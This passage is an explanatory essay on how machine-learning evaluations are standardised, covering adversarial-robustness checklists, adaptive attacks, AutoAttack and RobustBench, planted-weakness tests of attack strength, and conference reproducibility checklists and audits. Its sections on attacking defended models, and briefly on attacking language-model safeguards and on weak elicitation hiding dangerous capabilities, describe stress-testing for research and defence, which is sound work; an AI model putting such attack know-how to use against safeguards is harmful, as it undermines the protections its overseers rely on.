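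The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. One was originally reported to have only 16% accuracy under a strong attack, and the re-test found 15%. This fits the suggestion from reinforcement learning that more rigour tends to produce smaller claims.

### The 2019 checklist

The next year, Carlini and Athalye joined seven other researchers, including the authors of several well-known attacks and defences, to write the checklist. It has 25 main items in three groups: severe flaws that can invalidate a claim, common pitfalls, and problems that affect only some defences. The most important for a reader are these:

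| What to report | What it helps to expose |
|---|---|
| The threat model | A claim that nobody could refute |
| Results of adaptive attacks on the complete defence | Tests that used only attacks built for older defences |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | A defence that makes the model much worse at its job |
| The attack's success rate at each size of change, up to the size where it always succeeds | An attack that fails for technical reasons |
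| Whether doubling the length of the attack changes the result | An attack that stopped too early |
| All the settings of every attack | A result that nobody can repeat |
| The code and the trained model | Mistakes that only a re-test would find |

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being evaluated. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against such attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Existing attacks worked well against the defences of their time, but may fail against a new one by accident. Researchers who propose a defence therefore have to try as hard as they can to defeat it.

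The item about code came from Athalye and colleagues' experience with the ICLR defences. They had spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them, and when they wrote their paper, only four of the nine had complete public code.

Some items, such as stating the threat model, need only a paragraph of text, while others, such as carrying out an adaptive attack, can take weeks and have no clear end point. The robustness checklist explicitly covers both how to conduct a test and how to report it, whereas medicine's CONSORT list does not cover how to conduct a trial.

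"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" was published as a living document, in a version dated 18 February 2019. The researchers who wrote it put the source text on a public website, invited others to improve it and said the list of authors could change. They expected the common mistakes to change over time.

They also warned against relying on it. The first item is not to follow the list mindlessly, and the introduction describes the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They included each item because they knew of several flawed evaluations that it would have caught. The list therefore covers past mistakes well but offers no protection against new ones.

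### Adaptive attacks became normal and the defences still failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The code for every defence they examined was either public or supplied on request.

They then attacked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and defeated them all. For most, accuracy under attack fell to that of a model without the defence. They contacted each defence's team before publishing. One team did not reply, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

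In terms of the four levels of success, authors were now doing what the checklist asked, and outsiders could confirm this from the papers, but the conclusions were still wrong. The trend in adaptive attacks comes from three small sets of papers that researchers chose in different ways, so the exact shares mean little. The thirteen defences were not a random sample either. Tramèr and colleagues chose ones that illustrated different ideas, but they chose them before knowing the results and reported every one.

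Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known tools, so the failures were not due to a lack of technical knowledge. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Authors could call such an attack adaptive because it had been adapted to the earlier defence. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, so readers can infer little about an evaluation's strength from the length or complexity of the section describing it.

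They suspected that earlier critics, including themselves, were partly to blame. Papers about defeating a defence had usually described only the attack that worked, so readers could not learn how the researchers had found it or what they had tried first. The 2020 paper therefore describes each attempt in order, including the initial guesses about where the defence might fail. This suggests that a reporting standard should ask for the failed attempts and the reasoning behind them, as well as the final score.

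Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the evaluations of the thirteen defences gave no good reason to believe in the ideas behind them, but not that those ideas were worthless. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### One paper's completed checklist

Papers rarely show how their authors answered the 2019 checklist, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) printed their answers in an appendix to *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*. They train a classifier together with a second network that learns to produce adversarial examples for it. In the appendix, they say that their evaluation is trustworthy because they verified every item on the list.

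| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | The model has no detector of attacks, no obfuscated gradients and no component that cleans up pictures |
| Perform adaptive attacks | Two standard attacks, and the attack network from training |
| Report accuracy on unaltered pictures | "We reported" |
| Verify that the attacks have converged | A reference to a figure |
| Investigate the attack's settings | A reference to the same figure |

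The first answer describes the defence but not the attacker's goals, knowledge or limits. The main text does give the limit of 0.031 and states that attackers have white-box access, so the authors seem to have misread the question.

The second answer is more serious. Only one of the three attacks was designed for this defence, and it was also the one used to train the model. Under the checklist, authors should verify that adaptive attacks do better than any others. For the strongest model the appendix discusses, the purpose-built attack left accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, at 52.71%, while a standard attack left it at 52.12%, so the purpose-built attack was slightly weaker. The appendix passes this item by counting the standard attacks as adaptive.

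The figure cited in the last two answers shows results on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. The paper's highest scores, between 73% and 81%, are on CIFAR-10 and come from combining its method with an existing defence called adversarial interpolation training. None of the figures and tables cited as evidence in the appendix covers the combined models. Carlini and colleagues had listed releasing the code and trained model under severe flaws, but the appendix has no entry for it. A footnote on the first page promises the code after acceptance.

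Nothing suggests that Jiang and colleagues meant to mislead anyone. They did more tests than many authors, and readers can find these gaps only because the answers were published. A conference form with only tick boxes would have made that impossible. But a reviewer who counted the answers would have seen a nearly perfect checklist.

The same appendix checks for the five warning signs from 2018 and finds none. This had become a common argument. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that treated the five signs as a pass-or-fail test, even though Athalye and colleagues had said that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues looked for a defence that passed the test even though its apparent robustness came from obfuscated gradients. They found that this was true of parametric noise injection,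 which adds random noise inside the network.

In one of their comparisons, a network without the noise had 65.4% accuracy under a standard attack and a network with the noise had 70.3%. When they used an attack that averages out the noise, the second figure fell to 62.7%. The gain disappeared for every version of the defence they tried. They also concluded that the noise did harm, but this is less certain because it depends on comparing separately trained networks, and they don't report how much such networks vary between training runs. They recommend adding the averaging attack to the list of signs, but admit that the longer list might miss other cases.

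### A test that authors cannot choose for themselves

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wrote that evaluations could be poor even when researchers tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. They blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without manual adjustment for each new defence, so they built one, called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks, three white-box and one black-box, with the same settings for every model. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

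They ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding randomised defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models, and more than 30 points lower for 8 of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that needed far more computation. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

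Some of the smaller falls could be due to chance, because some of the original tests used only part of the dataset. With 1,000 pictures and a score near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points. But sampling error would have raised about as many scores as it lowered, and almost all went down. The overall results may have been worse than reported, since several authors did not reply to requests for their models or could not provide them.

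The re-test also changed which methods looked best. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at a limit of 8/255, the two highest published scores fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and from 66.9% to 26.9%. The third-highest fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%, which put that model first. A researcher using the published scores to choose a method to build on would have chosen badly.

The model whose accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.5% under AutoAttack used adversarial interpolation training, the method that Jiang and colleagues had extended. They trained their own copy for comparison, and none of the attacks they report for it brought its accuracy below 61.7%. The two copies were separate models, and AutoAttack's result does not show how robust the extended version was, but it does suggest that the attacks in the completed checklist were too weak for this kind of defence.

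Using several different attacks was essential. One model had 89.5% accuracy under the first of the four attacks and 0% under the second. Testing with only the first attack would have given an excellent result, even with many seeds and a narrow confidence interval.

The same group then helped turn the test into a public ranking. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the datasets and the limits on changes to inputs, and ran AutoAttack on submitted models instead of accepting the teams' own figures. To enter, a team must have a public paper and share its trained model with the organisers, though a team that supplies only its own AutoAttack result can be listed temporarily as unverified. By the 2021 revision, the site had more than 120 evaluations, and anyone could download over 80 of the models to test new attacks on them.

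In that revision, the best model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 66.56% under independent testing. Three years earlier, in 2018, the peer-reviewed paper "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" had reported 80% at the same limit.

Authors' own figures also seemed to have become more accurate. For the top three entries, the authors' results were between 0.01 and 0.06 points below the organisers', because the authors had run AutoAttack themselves and added another attack. These three entries came from only two papers, and authors whose figures hold up are more likely to appear at the top. Still, the differences were far smaller than the falls of 30 points in 2020.

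The ranking has remained in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench reports each entry's accuracy on unaltered pictures, as the 2019 checklist asked authors to do, but *VanillaBench* criticises it for listing no ordinary, undefended models. Readers therefore have no baseline for judging how much normal accuracy a defence loses.

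### Defences that a fixed test cannot judge

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness when classifying a picture, and models that run an optimisation procedure on each picture before labelling it. These exclusions closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. The organisers could not rely on AutoAttack to evaluate such models, and they preferred a trustworthy ranking of fewer defences to an open one with inflated scores.

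Croce and colleagues admit that excluding these types of defense may bias the ranking, and promise to relax the rules if somebody finds a reliable standard test for them. Until then, researchers who propose a new defense of an excluded type can't use the shared test to show that it works. They need to test it with an adaptive attack, and readers have to judge whether that attack was a good one.

A fixed test can also overstate the robustness of a model that meets all the rules. The original paper for one such model reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack gave 18.5%. More than 10 points of that reduction came from the black-box attack alone, which should not have done better than the white-box ones. This was one of the 2018 warning signs, so the RobustBench team restarted the black-box attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added a check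 for this sign to the software, which now prints a warning whenever the black-box attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the others. At the time of the 2021 revision, this model's entry was the only one on the site with the warning.

Authors may also, knowingly or not, design defences that stop these four attacks but not others. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit results from other attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found in a separate column. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such submissions and received too few to stay up to date. Combining submissions with a fixed test works better because the test gives every model a score at once, and volunteers only have to look for stronger attacks where they have reason to.

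Croce and Hein's automated test, AutoAttack, is mostly compatible with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate a proper evaluation, because Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. A low score from a fixed test is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a high score on AutoAttack shows only that its four attacks failed.

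### Planting a weakness to see whether the test finds it

Readers still need a way to tell whether a high robustness score reflects a strong defence or a weak attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing the attack itself. The evaluator makes a copy of the defended model that is certain to have a weakness, then runs the attack from the original evaluation on it. If the attack misses that weakness, its failure on the real model is very little evidence that the defence works.

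The copy replaces only the last step of the defended model, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a label, so whatever makes the defence hard to attack is still there. For each test picture, the researchers create some versions with small changes and others with changes exactly at the allowed limit, then train the new last step to tell the two groups apart. The original picture belongs to the first group, so every picture in the second group is within the allowed limit but gets a different label from the original. If the new step can't separate the groups perfectly, they skip that picture.

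They then report the share of pictures for which their attack finds a harmful change, and they require at least 95%. They also report the share for which random guessing finds one. If guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and passing the test is not evidence that the attack is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also defeated. All thirteen evaluations were too weak, and the test flagged eleven of them, including the evaluation of adversarial interpolation training.

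Nobody had previously shown that the evaluations of two of the defences were weak. For one defence, the original attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases, so the researchers checked the code and found that part of the model kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and ran the attack for longer, it found the planted weakness every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence tries to detect and reject altered pictures. The original attack ignored the detector, and an attack that took it into account reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

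The two misses show what kind of mistake the method can't catch. In one evaluation, the attack was sound but was run with the wrong input, so it tried to move the model away from the label it had predicted instead of the correct label. On pictures that the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the error. In the copy with the planted weakness, the model's label is always correct, so the mistake had no effect. In the other evaluation, random guessing found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make it harder to find.

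All thirteen evaluations were weak, so the figure of 11 out of 13 measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how often it would flag a good one. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from the improved attacks that later defeated the same defences, of which nine passed the test and four failed. Zimmermann and colleagues think that even stronger attacks exist in those four cases. That is plausible, but the four failures still show that an attack can fail this test and be strong enough to refute a claim.

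The method also leaves some choices to the person using it. The paper recommends starting with the hardest setting and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. That person could stop at a setting so easy that nearly any attack would pass, so a report needs to include the score, the settings and the success rate of random guessing. Models that produce their labels in unusual ways need their own version of the test.

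This test requires a different kind of evidence from the checklist. An author can truthfully write that the evaluation used adaptive attacks without knowing whether they were any good. A result of 4% on a planted weakness shows whether they were, before anyone has built a better attack. The idea could also apply beyond images, to dangerous-capability tests, where poor elicitation can hide what a model can do.

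### Why language models are harder to test

The field has since moved from image classifiers to language models, and researchers still call for adaptive attacks. Published defences for language models have also proved weaker when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them. The shared test has been much harder to apply to language models.

Defining robust accuracy requires a set of allowed changes and a correct answer. For pictures, researchers could agree on a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel and on the label "cat". Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A general-purpose language model has no single well-defined task to protect. An attacker can rephrase a request, lengthen it or spread it over several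 messages, and researchers have no obvious measure of distance for deciding which of these changes the defence should withstand.

It is also less clear when an attack has succeeded. If a model refuses a dangerous request but then gives half of the information anyway, one assessor might count that as a successful attack and another as a successful defence, so their totals could differ even if both report accurately. Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, trace this to mixing the question of whether the model behaves as it should with the question of whether an attacker can change that behaviour. Answering the second question requires first deciding what counts as good behaviour, which researchers on image classifiers never had to argue about.

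They also complain that researchers focus too much on defeating companies' proprietary models and too little on reproducible work with open ones. RobustBench needed the trained models so that its organisers could repeat every test and outsiders could try new attacks years later. If a company changes or withdraws its model, a published success rate can become impossible to check, however carefully the researchers recorded their settings.

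They propose working on smaller problems with measurable goals, alongside broader assessments, and building shared benchmarks and leaderboards for them. Image researchers accepted a similar trade-off. Carlini and colleagues called the usual bounds on pixel changes highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but defended them because they made claims precise enough to test. They thought a model that failed within these bounds would almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Researchers would have to show that the same is true of whichever smaller problem the field chooses for language models. Otherwise, a low score on it would be weak evidence about real attacks.

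## Asking authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper

Researchers could ignore the 2019 robustness checklist because no conference required them to fill it in. Conferences can require this because authors want their papers accepted. NeurIPS began requiring authors to complete its own checklist that same year, and several other large machine learning and language processing conferences have since adapted it.

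### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

Pineau and colleagues write that the programme combined a policy on code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and the checklist.

The code policy applied only to papers that proposed a new algorithm and tested it in experiments. NeurIPS "expected" code from their authors but did not enforce this, and it asked for the code only after a paper was accepted, by the deadline for the final version. Authors could release code that would not run without confidential data, special hardware or commercial software, as long as they explained why. They could also release a rewritten version of the program instead of the one they had run. That made the policy easier to follow, but someone who downloads the code can't be sure it produced the published numbers.

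The checklist had 17 items, including a clear description of the algorithm, the exact number of evaluation runs and clearly defined error bars. The organisers tested an earlier version on the final papers for NeurIPS 2018. In 2019 they made authors fill in the revised form twice, with the submission in May and with the final version in October. For each item, authors ticked "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and could add a comment.

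The challenge opened on 31 October, once the final papers were in, so that volunteers could use any code that came with them. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, often as a university course project, and NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of their reports. The organisers did not calculate a success rate from these reports because they thought the findings were too detailed to summarise so coarsely. No other part of the programme involved redoing experiments, so the checklist answers could not be compared with a success rate.

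### The choices behind the form

NeurIPS required authors to fill in the checklist but not to follow the practices it covered. An author who had trained a single model could tick "no" for error bars and still submit the paper. Any checklist like this gives authors a reason to tick "yes" untruthfully if "no" leads to rejection, and little reason to run more experiments if "no" has no consequences.

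The next checklist was designed to protect authors who answered honestly. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) told authors that answering "no" was fine in some cases and was not a ground for rejection. They promised to tell reviewers to reward authors who were open about limitations. They also put the checklist in the paper template, so that authors would see the questions while writing and reviewers would find the answers at the end of the PDF.

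Conferences have gradually let more people see the answers and asked authors to write more:

| Form | Who can read the answers | What authors write besides the tick |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | Reviewers | A comment, if they wish |
| Language-processing conferences, 2020–21 | Reviewers | A comment, if they wish |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Reviewers, and everyone if the authors keep the form in the final paper | A short reason, if they wish |
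| EMNLP 2025 (language processing) | Reviewers, and everyone once the paper is accepted | A section number for "yes", a reason for "no" |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers, and everyone once the paper is accepted | One or two sentences for every answer |

Reviewers may hold a "no" on the checklist against a paper, even if the conference says that "no" is acceptable. The best figures on this come from *Reproducibility in NLP*, in which Magnusson and colleagues analysed forms from four language-processing conferences. Their results suggest that reviewers were lenient. Submissions with and without code had nearly the same acceptance rate, even though reviewers rated those with code as more reproducible. Some authors presented new data but admitted on the form that they had neither shared it nor described how they collected it. The conferences accepted 28.9% of these submissions, compared with 39.4%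 of all submissions.

### More code under a policy that did not require it

In 2018, NeurIPS told authors that they "may" attach code, and fewer than half of the final papers included it. In 2019, NeurIPS expected code but did not require it, and the share was 74.4%. ICML, the second-largest machine learning conference, had a stricter policy that year. It said code would count in decisions about which papers to accept, and its share was 67%. Code sharing may have been rising generally, which could explain the difference because ICML's deadlines were earlier in the year, but the stricter wording did not obviously help.

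Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy on releasing code was enough for now. Some people had objected that companies would be unable to release proprietary software, but authors from companies often withheld their code at first and then released it with the final paper.

The figures for initial submissions are less impressive. *Reproducibility in NLP* reports that authors claimed to have supplied code with 38.8% of all submissions. Reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of those claims, or 27.7% of all submissions. A claim counted as confirmed if even one reviewer confirmed it. Pineau and colleagues report no similar check on the 74.4%.

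Reviewers made limited use of the code and the checklist answers. They noted that code was available in 5,298 reviews, looked at it in 2,255 of them and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the total. When asked about the checklist answers, 34% of reviewers said they had helped them evaluate a submission. The rest include reviewers who had not read the answers.

### Ten thousand forms from language-processing conferences

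*Reproducibility in NLP* covers 10,405 completed checklists, each with 17 or 18 items, from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. As a baseline, Magnusson and colleagues used 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist existed. Another team had read those papers and recorded whether each one contained certain information.

For eight of the ten comparable items, the share of accepted papers whose authors ticked "yes" was higher than the share of the 50 older papers that contained the information. Progress seems to have stopped after that. Among items whose wording and answer options stayed the same, no rate differed by more than 6.6 percentage points between any two of the four conferences, and the average difference was at most 2.2 points.

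The improvement since 2018 is probably smaller than it looks, because a reader counted the information in the older papers while the authors themselves vouched for the newer ones. Let $r$ be the true share of papers that contain an item, and let $f$ be the share of authors who tick "yes" even though their paper lacks it. If everyone whose paper does contain the item also ticks "yes", the forms will show

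$$r + f(1-r)$$

The NeurIPS code figures give a rough estimate of $f$. If 27.7% of submissions had code and 38.8% claimed it, then authors ticked "yes" for 11.1/72.3 of the submissions without code, which makes $f$ about 15%. Suppose that 40% of papers reported some item in 2018 and that nothing has changed since. The reader finds 40%, the forms show 49%, and the item appears to have gained nine points. Reviewers may have overlooked some code, so 15% could be too high for that item. Nobody has measured $f$ for most of the others.

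This can happen even when authors answer honestly. Comments on the forms show that, among authors who planned to release their code later, some ticked "yes" and others ticked "no" or "not applicable". Authors also know what a vague sentence in their own paper is supposed to mean, but other readers looking for the number of training runs may not find it there.

The 2018 rates may be too high as well, which would make the rises look smaller, because that sample contained only papers with experimental results, to which more of the items apply. The sample also had only 50 papers, so a share near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Eight of the ten rates rose, and some of that is probably real improvement, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

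The evidence for the stall is stronger, because authors answered the questions themselves at all four conferences and presumably exaggerated by about the same amount each time. Still, the forms cover little more than a year, which is a short time for habits to change.

### From a statement about harms to a question about them

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, meaning its possible effects on society, and set up a separate ethics review. The compulsory statement lasted one year. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in discussing these effects, so the 2021 checklist combined questions about reproducibility with one about possible negative effects.

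The 2020 section did not count towards the page limit, but from 2021 authors had to fit any discussion of harms within the limit. The chairs raised it from eight pages to nine and urged authors to use the extra page for this discussion, but authors could fill it with more results instead. NeurIPS (2026) still tells authors to consider harms, but it no longer requires a section on them, and authors can answer the checklist question with "not applicable".

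Language-processing researchers adopted a similar checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for several of the field's conferences, based its Responsible NLP Research checklist largely on the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, the earlier reproducibility checklist and a checklist on the responsible use of data. EMNLP 2025 published the completed checklists for all its accepted papers, and Jinnath and Zhao collected 3,214 of these checklists.

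Jinnath and Zhao found that authors were more likely to tick "yes" for questions about reproducibility than for those about ethics and social effects. In the main track, 53% did not say that they had discussed the potential risks of their work. Authors who ticked "no" were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were either missing (213 of them) or no more than ten words long. Word count is a crude way to judge the short explanations, as Jinnath and Zhao admit, since "We release no data" is a complete answer in four words.

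The "yes" answers had problems too. Authors had to cite the section of the paper that addressed each question, and some cited their "Limitations" section for risks even though it covered only technical weaknesses. The worst form had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, so a reviewer would have had to search most of the paper to check any answer.

In Jinnath and Zhao's detailed count for the main track, 281 of 1,809 forms (15.5%) contained contradictory answers, a higher share than the 6% in their paper's summary. Typically, authors answered that their work neither used nor created data, code or models, and then that the paper documented them. A web form could block such answers automatically, and Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling the follow-up questions whenever the main answer is "no".

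These faults are visible only because EMNLP published the forms; the four earlier conferences had kept theirs private. Magnusson and colleagues recommended publication partly to make authors more accountable, but publication alone clearly did not make them careful.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS now rejects any paper submitted without a checklist before reviewers see it. The checklist has 16 questions. Under the 2026 template, authors are supposed to justify each answer in one or two sentences, even if the answer is "not applicable", but these justifications are still optional according to the conference's separate guide. For 2026, AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, also requires a reproducibility checklist in the final version of each paper.

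Answering "no" to a checklist question is still not generally a reason for NeurIPS to reject a paper. The template even suggests that authors can justify leaving out error bars by saying they would take too much computation. But it warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably when the question is whether the paper's claims match its results, or whether it gives enough information to reproduce its main experiments. Authors do not have to release code, but they must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions or access to the model.

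The question about error bars has improved. In 2019, authors only had to say whether they had clearly defined their error bars. In its current guide, NeurIPS asks them to state what source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors can still choose whichever of the two is shorter, but they have to say which they used.

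None of these rules requires anyone to compare the answers with the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that an author who fabricated the results could fill in such a form as easily as anyone else.

### Checking the answers

Nobody seems to have published a large audit of NeurIPS checklist answers against the papers they describe. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) made a small comparison to test whether language models could do this checking. A researcher answered the 18 checklist questions for 15 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and compared the results with the authors' answers. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate for the conference, and five of the papers were chosen by hand. The researcher also consulted the authors' answers before finalizing his or her own.

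In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model that checked authors' checklist answers (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024, *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Authors could send in a paper and its checklist before the deadline. GPT-4 read the paper and commented on each answer, and only the authors saw the comments. There were 234 submissions. Of the authors who answered a survey afterwards, about 70% found the assistant useful and about 70% planned to make changes.

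The assistant told every author to improve at least 8 of the 15 answers, and told more than half of them to improve 12 or 13, so a reviewer could not have used its comments to pick out the careless forms. Inaccuracy was a complaint in 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems, and excessive strictness in 14.

It also seems to have changed the checklist answers more than the papers. Of 35 responses in which authors described the changes they planned, 14 mentioned writing fuller justifications on the checklist, and six mentioned adding details of experiments, data or computing to the paper. When authors resubmitted a paper, more than half of the justifications they had rewritten were at least twice as long as before. Goldberg and colleagues then showed that an author could get a better verdict by having an AI system rewrite the justifications, without changing the paper.

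A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes. But a checker given only the manuscript and the author's justifications can't verify that the code does what the paper describes.

STAI-X 2026, a much smaller conference, went further and had an AI agent run the code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe the process in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. Authors filled in one row of a checklist for every table and figure of results, giving the command that produces the result, the expected output and how much it might vary. They also stated whether the files they had supplied could reproduce all, part or none of the result. The agent tried to reproduce each result and drafted requests to the authors, and human reviewers decided which to send. The conference would not publish a paper until its authors had dealt with the requests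 they received.

The audit covered 133 results in 36 accepted papers. The agent's first check succeeded for 48 results and failed for 85, but in 68 of the failures it judged that the authors did not need to fix anything. They might, for example, have declared that the data were private or that the full experiment would take too long. Three of the results that passed still needed an explanation or a repair. After human review, the conference raised 20 issues with ten of the papers, including missing code, programs that crashed and differences between the code and the paper. It closed all 20 after the authors responded, although in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

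Ten of the 36 papers had a problem serious enough to raise, even though reviewers had accepted them and their authors had completed a detailed form. This is a single small conference, and its rate may not apply elsewhere. The more general difficulty is that the authors' answers affected both what the agent inspected and whether it asked for changes, as Dong and colleagues found when they repeated the audit of those ten papers with blank checklists. This influence is partly intended, because there is no point in demanding data that an author can't legally share. But an author who declares a result only partly reproducible will face fewer demands, so a conference that copies the scheme also needs rules about which excuses it will accept.

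### Signs that authors are not really answering

Some authors tick "yes" to everything, as on 664 of the 10,405 forms (about 6%) studied in *Reproducibility in NLP*. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the conferences accepted the all-"yes" submissions at rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were just trying to get past the form. The lower acceptance rate also suggests that reviewers were judging the papers rather than counting the ticks.

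The form included an attention check, which asked whether the paper clearly described its model or method, and 96.3% ticked "yes". This catches people who tick "no" or "not applicable" all the way down, but not those who tick "yes". A question that most honest authors would not answer with "yes" works better, and the form contained one by accident. It asked whether authors had described how they collected any new data, and more than half of the submissions had no new data to describe. NAACL 2021 let authors leave questions blank, and 7.2% left the whole form empty, which was at least not misleading, while another 6.4% ticked "yes" throughout.

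Misuse of "not applicable" is harder to catch because the answer is often correct. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said that error bars did not apply to 36% of submissions. They also said that they had described how they ran their experiments in 89% of submissions, so at least 25% must have had experiments even though their authors called error bars inapplicable. If authors choose "not applicable" for far more papers than the question could fail to fit, that is a warning sign.

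In the current NeurIPS guide, "not applicable" on the question about error bars means that the paper has no experiments. But the guide's general instructions also allow that answer when information is "not available". An author who ran experiments but never calculated error bars could therefore tick "no" under the first instruction or "not applicable" under the second. A standard for safety evaluations should have separate answers for a test that the developer could have run but didn't and a test that could not be run on the model.

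A checklist completed at submission can't show whether authors will keep a promise to release code. A broken promise appears as a "yes" on the checklist with no link in the final paper, or with a link to an empty page. NAACL 2022 offered a badge to authors who linked to their code, and checked that the code was there. Only 24.3% of papers took part, whereas 45.9% of submissions to the four earlier conferences had claimed to link to code. The badge was optional, so the gap does not measure broken promises. To measure those, a conference would have to list every paper whose authors promised code and open each link before publishing the final version, while it can still hold the paper back.

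## Judging whether a checklist caused the improvement

Machine learning papers describe their experiments more fully now than they did before conferences introduced checklists. The checklists may not have caused this improvement, because authors could have been changing their habits anyway. Finding out requires estimating what authors would have reported without a checklist, which nobody can observe directly.

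### 56,800 papers from five conferences

Coakley and colleagues published the largest attempt in June 2026. They collected 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 from five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). Using a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they classed 52,328 of the papers as empirical and recorded which of seven items the text of each contained: pseudocode, access to the code, a public dataset, how the data was divided for training and testing, the hardware, the software with version numbers, and the experiment's settings.

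They developed the model's instructions using 400 papers that people had labelled for an earlier project. To check the results, they labelled another 160 randomly chosen papers. Gemini's labels matched theirs on 156 of the 160 papers for hardware, 149 for code, and 128 for experimental settings, its worst item. It slightly overcounted papers with code, finding 81 where the human readers found 74.

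| Share of empirical papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 13% | 69% |
| A public dataset | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

A paper that uses a well-known benchmark counts as having a public dataset, even if its authors released no data of their own. The model also could not open links to check whether the code was there. Even so, these errors are too small to have produced such large changes.

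### Testing whether progress sped up

NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR introduced an optional reproducibility statement in 2022. For each item at each conference, Coakley and colleagues fitted one straight line to the yearly percentages before the change and another to those from the year of the change onward. If a checklist speeds up progress, the second line should be steeper.

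Seven items at five conferences give 35 comparisons. If checklists make no difference, each comparison is like a coin toss, and about half of the second lines should be steeper. Of the 35, 15 were steeper, and 35 coin tosses give at least 15 heads 84% of the time (p = 0.84). Significance at the 5% level would have required at least 23 steeper lines.

An appendix lists which items each conference asked about, which allows a more specific test. If the checklists worked, progress should have sped up more often on the items they asked about than on the others. It sped up in 12 of the 26 cases where the conference had asked for the item (46%) and in 3 of the 9 where it had not (33%). One more speedup among the nine would have made the two rates almost equal, so this isn't evidence of an effect either.

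### Why hardware was different

Hardware was the only item for which progress sped up at all five conferences. The slopes below are in percentage points a year.

| Conference | Asked about hardware | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | From 2019 | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| ICML | From 2023 | 1.56 | 7.35 |
| AAAI | From 2021 | 1.05 | 1.92 |
| IJCAI | From 2021 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| ICLR | No | 1.62 | 2.17 |

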